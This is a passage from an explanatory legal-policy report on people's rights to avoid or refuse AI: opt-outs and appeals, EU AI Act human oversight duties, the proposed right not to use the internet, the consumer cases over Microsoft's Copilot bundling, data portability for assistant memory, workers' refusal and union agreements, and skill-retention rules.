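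The exceptions to the opt-out requirement are broad. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse opt-outs for some decisions about hiring, admissions, allocating work and pay, as long as the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

Appeals cost less to run than opt-outs because people review only the disputed cases, but they also offer less protection. Someone has to realise that a decision was wrong before appealing it, and the reviewer sees the machine's decision first and may repeat its mistake, as even very experienced radiologists did when given wrong automated suggestions. After an opt-out, the reviewer can start from the file without seeing a machine's answer.

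Colorado's 2024 AI law also favoured appeals. As originally passed, it let people appeal harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026 and returned to the subject in that year's session, so the original text shows one way to design such a right but may not reflect what Coloradans can claim today.

### Whether an overseer can use her powers

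The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

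These duties were due to apply from August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval in June. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The analyst may never benefit, because the list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but probably not drafting reports on disputed claims.

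If Article 14 did cover her, her employer could no longer give her a tool without a way to reject its output. That would give her more authority, but she would still have to know when to use it. If the assistant gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and she catches 80 percent of the errors, 10 wrong decisions go out. If her skill has faded and she catches 40 percent, 30 go out, even though her legal powers are the same.

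Making a human overseer aware of automation bias would not be enough to prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew their aid could fail and followed it anyway, and 20 hours of training did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors from faulty advice. An overseer who distrusted everything would also overturn correct decisions.

The competence requirement could have more effect, depending on how regulators interpret it. If it means only that overseers must understand the software, a short course would be enough. If it means that they must be able to judge a case without the software, employers would have to test how well staff do this and give them time to practise. The second interpretation fits the purpose of Article 14 much better, because a person who cannot judge the case has little basis for overriding the system.

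An organisation could have a few skilled people audit a sample of decisions and halt the system if the error rate rose, rather than require every overseer to be an expert. This seems a sensible use of scarce skill, and it might catch faults that no individual overseer would see. But it wouldn't help a claimant whose wrong decision fell outside the sample. Halting the system also requires enough people to take over the work, which would take the analyst's company hundreds of extra hours a week.

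### A person to deal with

In October 2022 the White House's science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. One of its five principles was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems and deal with a human instead, where appropriate, and reach someone who can quickly consider and fix problems. A later presidential order and instructions to federal agencies built on the blueprint (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024, *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*).

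The Blueprint was never binding. The instructions of March 2024 came closer, because they told agencies to offer a human alternative, where practicable, when AI affected people's rights. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. That April his administration issued new instructions, which kept human oversight and the chance to appeal a decision afterwards but dropped the general option to opt out beforehand.

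Russia may go further. Its Ministry of Digital Development has drafted rules that would require companies to warn customers before using AI to serve them and to transfer anyone who asks to a human operator, according to www1.ru's *The Right to Human Contact*. The planned start is September 1, 2027. The report comes from a small news site and describes a draft that other government bodies were still reviewing, so it is weak evidence of what Russia will enact.

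In that form, the Russian right would be broader than Article 22, because it would apply to ordinary service as well as to decisions with serious consequences. But it could achieve very little if, for example, a customer who was refused a refund by a chatbot reaches an operator who can only repeat the refusal. The Blueprint's wording is better here because it specifies a person who can remedy the problem.

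### The right not to use the internet

In Völkerrechtsblog's *It's All About Choice* (2021), the legal scholar Dariusz Kloza proposed a more basic right, the right not to use the internet. Ten years earlier, he and a colleague had defended a right to internet access. Since then, he argued, using the internet had gone from a choice to a near obligation, because people needed it for banking, travel forms and social assistance. He thought it was often unfair to take away that choice, and equally unfair to force people to go online if they lacked the skills or the money.

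No article of the European Convention on Human Rights mentions a right not to use the internet, so Kloza argued from similar cases. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for an Icelandic man who had to join an association to keep his licence, establishing that freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. In another case, the court protected a prisoner's access to legal information specifically through the internet. Kloza asked whether forcing people to use a particular means of getting information could violate the Convention, if the Convention can protect access to that means.

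He also cited a contrary case. In 1986 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, saw no violation in a rule that pupils must wear a uniform to attend school. Perhaps a duty to fill in a web form is more like wearing a uniform than joining an association. He suggested that authorities could either offer an offline alternative or show that requiring people to use the internet was lawful, legitimate and proportionate.

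Four years later, the essay collection *The Right Not to Use the Internet* (Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea, treating it as a question about democracy as well as individual rights. In *Series editors' preface*, Kużelewska and Kloza (2025) call non-use "a human right in the making" and say that other people's rights and interests would limit it.

In *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025) draw on four existing rights. Privacy includes some control over how one lives, and self-determination includes deciding how to engage with technology. Freedom of expression may include choosing a medium, and equality protects people whom online services shut out. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly has said that over 40 percent of Europe's population lacks basic digital skills.

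They conclude that people already have this right in Europe. That is optimistic, because the judgments they rely on concerned other matters, such as assisted suicide, trade unions and blocked websites. They accept that a claimant would have to show more than trivial inconvenience, and that a court would weigh the claimant's interest in staying offline against the savings from moving services online. A court would also ask whether the state could get most of those savings while keeping an offline option.

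Some writers think a separate human right is unrealistic for now, partly because human rights are universal and many people in Africa and Latin America still have no internet access. This reason is weak because a right can belong to everyone even if only some people are in a position to have it violated. Their better reason is that a new right would add little if courts read the existing ones generously. Supporters of a separate right reply that it would give officials a clear rule before anyone had to sue.

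Some places already require alternatives to online services, but the rules differ in whom they protect. In June 2022, France's highest administrative court ruled on online-only applications for certain immigration procedures. It found no general right to a paper form, but held that the government had to help people who struggled with the website and provide another route for those who still could not use it. A 2021 decree in the Belgian region of Wallonia goes further, according to Kużelewska and colleagues, by keeping paper available to anyone who prefers it. Spanish law also lets individuals choose, with exceptions, whether to deal with public bodies electronically, though Laukyte thinks its purpose is to include everyone, not to help people leave digital life.

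Voters in the Swiss cantons of Geneva and Neuchâtel added a right to digital integrity to their cantonal constitutions in 2023 and 2024 respectively, each with more than 90 percent in favour. Geneva's version, Article 21A, includes a right to an offline life and protection against abuse of personal data. These majorities show that the principle is popular, but not how much voters would pay for it, because they did not have to choose between an offline counter and a tax cut.

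### How far the argument reaches AI

Kloza's original proposal already covered new technologies in general, and much of his reasoning applies when a person has to use an assistant herself. An office that accepts applications only through a chatbot turns an option into an obligation, just as it would with an online form. Someone may object to the chatbot because she wants to keep her ability to write, doesn't want to share her troubles with a company, or simply dislikes it.

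The argument from equality applies less well to AI assistants. Many people who can't manage a web form can speak, and an assistant that asks one question at a time may be the easiest way for them to apply. The visually impaired man might lose a great deal if his council replaced its assistant with a paper form, so for people like him, a right not to use AI is worth having only if the AI remains available.

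AI is also harder to avoid than the internet. People usually know when they are online, but they may not notice when an office uses a model to sort their paper letters. Kużelewska and colleagues endorse a principle called "click–call–connect", under which citizens can choose between a website, the telephone and a face-to-face meeting. But an AI assistant may now answer the telephone, so choosing an offline option no longer guarantees contact with a human.

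This makes it important to say which objection a law is meant to respect. A woman who refuses to talk to a machine needs a human alternative, while one who refuses to let a machine judge her needs something like Article 22, possibly without the exceptions. If she objects to any use of AI on her file, the office would have to run a separate process without it, from the mailroom to the final decision. That would be much harder to provide than a staffed counter, and the case for it is weaker, since a program that sorts the post has little effect on her life.

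### Cost, quality and low uptake

The cost objection is serious because a counter costs about the same to keep open however few people visit. Suppose two clerks cost €90,000 a year in a town of 100,000 people, or 90 cents per resident. With 15,000 visits a year, each visit costs €6. If all but 900 visits move online, each remaining visit costs €100, and closing the counter looks like an obvious saving. But the cost per resident is still only 90 cents, and residents who don't use the counter also benefit from it, because they may need it after an illness, a locked account or a system failure.

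This argument doesn't justify every counter. An office could open one two mornings a week or share it with other agencies, and a small business may not be able to afford one at all. Kużelewska and colleagues accept reasonable limits but ask that banks, healthcare providers and utilities offer non-digital access without extra fees or delay. Other customers would most likely pay for that access, which seems fairer for services people can't do without than for film recommendations.

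A human may also be slower or less accurate. In Goh and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than most of the doctors, so a patient who insisted on a doctor working unaided might get a worse diagnosis. This is a reason to tell her about the difference and let her choose if the consequences fall mainly on her, but to limit her choice if they would fall on other people. Kużelewska and colleagues would likewise not let anyone refuse a technology in a way that harms others.

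Some of the difference in quality between human and automated service may come from how an office staffs the human one. If human service takes six weeks and automated service takes two days, a claimant with no savings can't choose the human, even if the law allows it. The clerks may also be out of practice. Two clerks sharing 900 cases a year would each handle about two every working day, which should help them stay able to decide cases without the automated system. People who opt out can therefore help preserve a skill the office would need in an outage.

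Low use of the option to reach a human is hard to interpret, which complicates the argument that an option few people choose may not be worth protecting. If 1 percent of applicants ask for a human, the others may be happy with the machine, may not know they have a choice, or may be unable to wait. An office could find out by telling a randomly chosen group about the option and offering them human service that is just as fast. If hardly anyone in that group asked for a person, the office could reasonably keep a smaller human service.

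Low uptake is a greater problem for California's approach than for Article 22, because an opt-out helps only people who use it. A company can comply fully while still automating almost every decision. A prohibition like Article 22's also protects claimants who never read the notice, but it can deny a quick automated decision to people who would prefer one. Article 22 addresses this by allowing automated decisions with explicit consent, but consent is a meaningful choice only if people who withhold it can get a human decision in reasonable time.

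## Legal protection for leaving a product or refusing AI at work

A claimant can sometimes insist that a person, rather than software alone, take part in deciding his case. A customer whose word processor adds an AI assistant and raises its price at renewal has to rely on consumer law, while an analyst whose manager orders her to use an assistant has to rely on employment law. Legislators wrote most of these rules before AI assistants were common, so regulators and courts are still working out how they apply.

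### The Microsoft 365 cases

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family in Australia, its home subscriptions to Word, Excel, Outlook and other apps. It also raised the price from each subscriber's next renewal. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, took Microsoft to court. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million subscribers by telling them that they had to either accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. They could also have moved to a "Classic" plan, which kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot.

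| Annual plan | With Copilot | Classic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$159 | A$109 | A$50 |
| Family, Australia | A$179 | A$139 | A$40 |
| Personal, UK | £84.99 | £59.99 | £25 |

Subscribers could find the Classic plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" in their account settings and going to the next page. Microsoft's two emails and its blog post about the price increase did not mention the plan, and the ACCC learned of it partly from customers' complaints and Reddit. The ACCC told the court that hiding the plan "minimised the number of consumers opting out of AI integration", according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. If all 2.7 million people had paid the annual difference, it would have cost them A$108 million to A$135 million a year in total. The real loss would be smaller, because some would have chosen Copilot anyway.

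Microsoft apologised in November 2025 for not being clearer (Microsoft, 2025). It offered to refund the difference to subscribers who switched to Classic by the end of the year. *Microsoft's Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* (Willing, 2025) reported problems with the refunds on the day the offer went out.

Microsoft is still defending the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (July 2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, says Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plan. But Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect the product to change, and that Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for customers who were already leaving. Microsoft also says that the emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a support article and another blog post mentioned Classic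 in January 2025.

Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with these arguments, because Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader. A message that lists a customer's choices but leaves out a cheaper one can be misleading, even if the company mentions that option elsewhere. Microsoft also calls Classic a lesser product because it would not get new AI features, but that is a poor reason for not mentioning it to people who wanted their software to stay as it was.

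The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote about the case. The maximum penalty for each breach is the largest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court cannot determine that benefit, 30 percent of Microsoft's adjusted turnover over the period.

In November 2026 the same court dismissed a different claim against Microsoft under the same consumer law. One man had sued over emails he exchanged with Microsoft staff about his browser-security idea (Carolino, 2026, *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*). The case did not concern Copilot, so the ruling gives no guidance on how the ACCC's case will end.

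European regulators have begun similar inquiries. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened one in June, saying that Microsoft seemed to have given customers the information in fragments and moved them to the higher price by default. It is considering whether this practice was aggressive as well as unclear. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation on July 27 to examine whether, before renewal, customers got key information about their options and the difference in cost (*Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA has made no finding and plans an update by the end of 2026.

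British Microsoft 365 subscribers got Copilot at no extra cost until their plans ran out, and Microsoft then moved them to the more expensive version unless they opted out (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*.

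All three regulators are examining what Microsoft told its customers, and none argues that Microsoft had to offer a version without AI. Microsoft says it will eventually discontinue Classic, and the ACCC warns that the company could change the options at any time. Even if the ACCC wins, subscribers may get their money back but later find that the only plan on sale includes Copilot.

The cases also leave out software that employers buy. A separate CMA inquiry into Microsoft's market power covers Copilot for businesses and public bodies, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. The inquiry might help the analyst's employer get better terms, but it would not let the analyst refuse to use software her employer has bought.

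### Rules on renewals and manipulative interfaces

A *subscription trap* is a subscription that is much easier to start than to end. A *dark pattern* is an interface that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a cancel button that takes five screens to reach. *What the ACCC's case against Microsoft tells us about the hidden dangers* (Jemal, 2025) cites Australian research in which one person in ten had given up trying to cancel a subscription and kept paying.

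In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars companies from misleading consumers, including by hiding information they need for a decision. A 2019 directive on digital content deals more directly with changes to products. During a contract, a company may add something the product doesn't need only if the contract allows it for a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company explains the change clearly. If the change makes the product noticeably worse for the consumer, they can usually leave without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

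This rule gives companies only a weak reason to keep an AI-free version available. An assistant that a user can ignore probably doesn't make her word processor worse in the directive's sense, though she might argue that one she can't remove does. The rule also matters much less at renewal, when the company can propose a new price for the next period.

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that it would blacklist dark patterns and add an off switch for addictive features and subscriptions. The European Parliament and the member states have yet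 to take positions, so the proposal does not yet protect anyone. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome much of the text but leave open whether it would protect people well when AI agents are involved.

In Britain, the CMA is using a national ban on misleading practices against Microsoft. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also has rules for subscriptions, which the government expects to bring into force in spring 2027. Companies will have to give key information before customers sign up, send reminders before renewals and make it straightforward to leave. Customers will also get a cooling-off period after some renewals, which would help someone who notices Copilot only when the higher charge appears on their bank statement.

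The United States has no equally broad federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to require sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck down its "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC still enforces a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose the important terms, get informed consent before charging and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case under that law over its Prime membership.

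California goes further by requiring a company that raises a subscription price to tell customers between 7 and 30 days beforehand and explain how to cancel. The company can make a retention offer to someone cancelling online, but it must simultaneously show a direct way to finish cancelling. An email with the new price and a cancellation link would meet the notice requirement even if it didn't mention a cheaper plan. The customer would then have to rely on general laws against deception, as the ACCC is doing in Australia.

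Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* sensibly recommends that a company adding AI to an existing product use its renewal notice to explain what is changing, what customers will pay and whether they can keep the existing service without the new features. A company could follow all of this advice and still not let customers keep the existing service.

### Taking an assistant's memory along

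Price keeps people with a provider, but so does the fact that they may also lose what the assistant has stored about them if they leave. Suppose the analyst also has a private AI assistant account that holds her conversations, her uploaded files, her instructions to avoid jargon, and a profile that includes the system's inference that she is anxious about money. Three EU laws give people some right to take data elsewhere (*data portability*), but each covers a different part of this record.

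Article 20 of the GDPR lets a user receive the personal data she has "provided" to a company in a machine-readable format, as long as the company processes it automatically on the basis of her consent or a contract. European data protection authorities interpret "provided" to include observed data, such as a log of her activity, but not what the company infers from it. The right therefore covers her prompts, files and instructions, but not a guess that she is anxious. A stored memory can be hard to classify. "Dislikes jargon" counts as provided if she said it, but as an inference if the system derived it from how she edited its drafts.

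Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a user can ask for a copy of the inferences a company has drawn about her, because they are personal data, but the company does not have to supply them in a form that a rival assistant can use.

The Digital Markets Act gives users of very large platforms a stronger right to free, continuous access to the data they provide or generate. This would let someone keep a second assistant up to date before switching to it. The right applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. Virtual assistants are eligible, but the Commission designated none in its first rounds, in 2023 and 2024.

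The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers connected devices and the assistants that control them, so a household could take the data that its heating system generates when someone adjusts it by voice. The act also requires cloud providers to help customers switch, and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. These switching rules would probably cover many assistants sold as online services.

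| Right | Conversations, files and instructions | Inferred profile |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Yes, though the status of the assistant's replies is less clear | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy | A copy |
| Digital Markets Act | Yes, if the Commission has designated the assistant | Uncertain |
| Data Act, connected devices | Only data from using the device | No |
| Data Act, cloud switching | Yes, what the customer put in and got out | Not if it would reveal the provider's trade secrets |

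At work, the customer under the Data Act is the analyst's employer, so the employer decides whether to move. Her files also contain claimants' personal data, which she could not simply copy to a private account. These rights, like the memory exports some companies offer, mostly help people who are changing assistants.

### An argument for a right to refuse

Someone who wants to refuse AI altogether would need a different kind of right. *The Right to Refuse AI* (Da Ros, 2026) looks for one in Italian and European law and bases it on protecting the environment, dignity in care and freedom of thought.

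Da Ros starts from people who have refused to use AI. One, the owner of a yoga retreat business in London, objected to the energy that data centres consume. Da Ros links this objection to the Italian constitution, which since 2022 has protected the environment in the interest of future generations. A second reason for refusing is that AI in medicine might leave patients feeling reduced to statistics and weaken their trust in doctors. The third comes from a woman who thought that asking an assistant to plan her day would stop her thinking for herself. Da Ros would protect refusal on this ground through freedom of thought, which courts have treated as absolute but seldom defined.

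Da Ros argues that a right to refuse AI becomes more important as people gain a right to benefit from it. If a patient can demand a diagnosis that uses AI, her doctor has a duty to use it, and new duties tend to produce new conscientious objectors. Italian law already lets people object to taking part in abortions and animal experiments. A 2018 case in Ontario shows how a duty to use AI might arise. A judge reduced a lawyer's costs partly because AI research tools would have shortened the preparation. The lawyer was still allowed to work by hand, but someone had to bear the cost of the extra hours.

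The three grounds differ in strength. Da Ros cites an estimate that one GPT-4o query used 0.43 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in two and a half minutes, so a single refusal saves very little. A worker can still object on grounds of conscience, just as a vegetarian can object to meat even though one meal saves few animals. But the small saving makes it harder to argue that refusing has a practical environmental benefit.

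The dignity argument for letting doctors refuse AI depends on how well they do without it. Italy's code of medical ethics lets doctors refuse work that conflicts with their conscience or scientific convictions, unless refusing would seriously and immediately harm the patient. Da Ros argues that patients lose nothing essential if the doctor treats them by ordinary means. But if AI-supported screening finds more cancers, as it did in Sweden, a doctor who refuses it imposes a risk on patients who may not share the objection. A patient who refuses AI in her own care has a much better claim, because she takes on the risk herself.

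The right to freedom of thought comes closest to addressing the concern that people will lose their own judgement. Courts have mainly used it to stop governments from punishing people for their beliefs or forcing beliefs on them, and an employer who asks for AI-drafted reports isn't obviously doing either. The argument for applying it would be stronger if an employee had to let an assistant plan her work, suggest her opinions and assess her reasoning all day.

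Da Ros also cites the power that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives to overseers of high-risk systems, but accepts that this power can't support a general right and that no law yet states one explicitly.

### What a worker who refuses can rely on

A worker who acts alone in refusing to use AI is in a weak position unless a specific right protects her. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. In Britain and Australia, refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can justify dismissal, though the employer still has to act fairly. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, failed to sign up for AI coding tools within a week.

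Discrimination law can help people who refuse AI because of their religion or a disability. American employers must accommodate a religious practice unless doing so would substantially burden the business, a standard the Supreme Court set in 2023 in the case of a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. British law also protects philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal held that a man's belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify, which might help someone who refuses AI for environmental reasons. A wish to maintain one's drafting skills is less likely to count as a protected belief. Even if a belief is protected, an employer could still defend a rule requiring AI use as a proportionate way to meet a legitimate aim.

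Workers have more power collectively. In France, companies above a certain size must consult an elected works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because staff had begun using them in a pilot before the council had finished its review. German works councils can block technology capable of monitoring staff until they reach an agreement with the employer. But in 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The council's power over monitoring did not apply because use was voluntary and the employer could not see what staff did with ChatGPT.

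These decisions protect the consultation process, under which a French works council can demand information and delay the introduction of an AI tool, but the employer can go ahead once the council has given its opinion, even a negative one. A works council may also have little influence when using the AI is optional and the pressure to use it comes from a quota.

Collective agreements can protect a worker's right to refuse AI. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, won this protection after its 2023 strike. The agreement, which was due to run until May 2026, barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT. Writers who wanted to use it needed the studio's consent. The agreement also barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit, so they had less to gain from pressing writers to use AI.

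Other agreements mainly require notice. Politico's agreement with its journalists' union required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would substantially affect their jobs, and to have humans oversee AI used in newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the agreement with two AI products. The ruling shows that such clauses can be enforced, but journalists may still have to use the tool after the notice period ends.

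A clause like the writers' would let the analyst enforce her employer's promise. Because she has a quota, her union would also have to negotiate either a workload that someone drafting by hand could meet or pay that did not depend on matching colleagues who use the assistant.

### Laws that require people to keep a skill

None of these protections would restore a skill that someone has lost. A person can get a refund from a successful consumer claim, a file of their data from a portability request, and compensation or perhaps their old job back from a successful employment claim.

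A few safety laws require people to be able to work without automation. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to recover from a stall or a loss of control. Pilots repeat this training at set intervals, so they maintain the skill. International rules for merchant ships require navigating officers to show that they can find their position from the sun and stars. That requirement is weaker, because officers can generally renew their certificates based on recent service at sea, even if they haven't used a sextant.

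If the analyst's employer were an insurer in the EU, the closest equivalent would be the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025, it has required financial companies to make and test plans for leaving, without disrupting their business, any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. Handling claims could well be such a function. But the company could meet this duty by arranging for a second AI provider to take over, even if none of its analysts could still draft a report without AI.

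An aviation-style rule would require the insurer to test its analysts without the assistant and give them paid time to practise. Regulators accept that cost for pilots because a failure can kill hundreds of people and leaves no time to relearn. The same reasoning could extend to emergency dispatchers or doctors who read scans. The rule is harder to justify for claims reports, where an insurer can usually correct a mistake later. It becomes easier to justify if so many insurers depend on the same few assistants that one failure would stop them all from paying claims.
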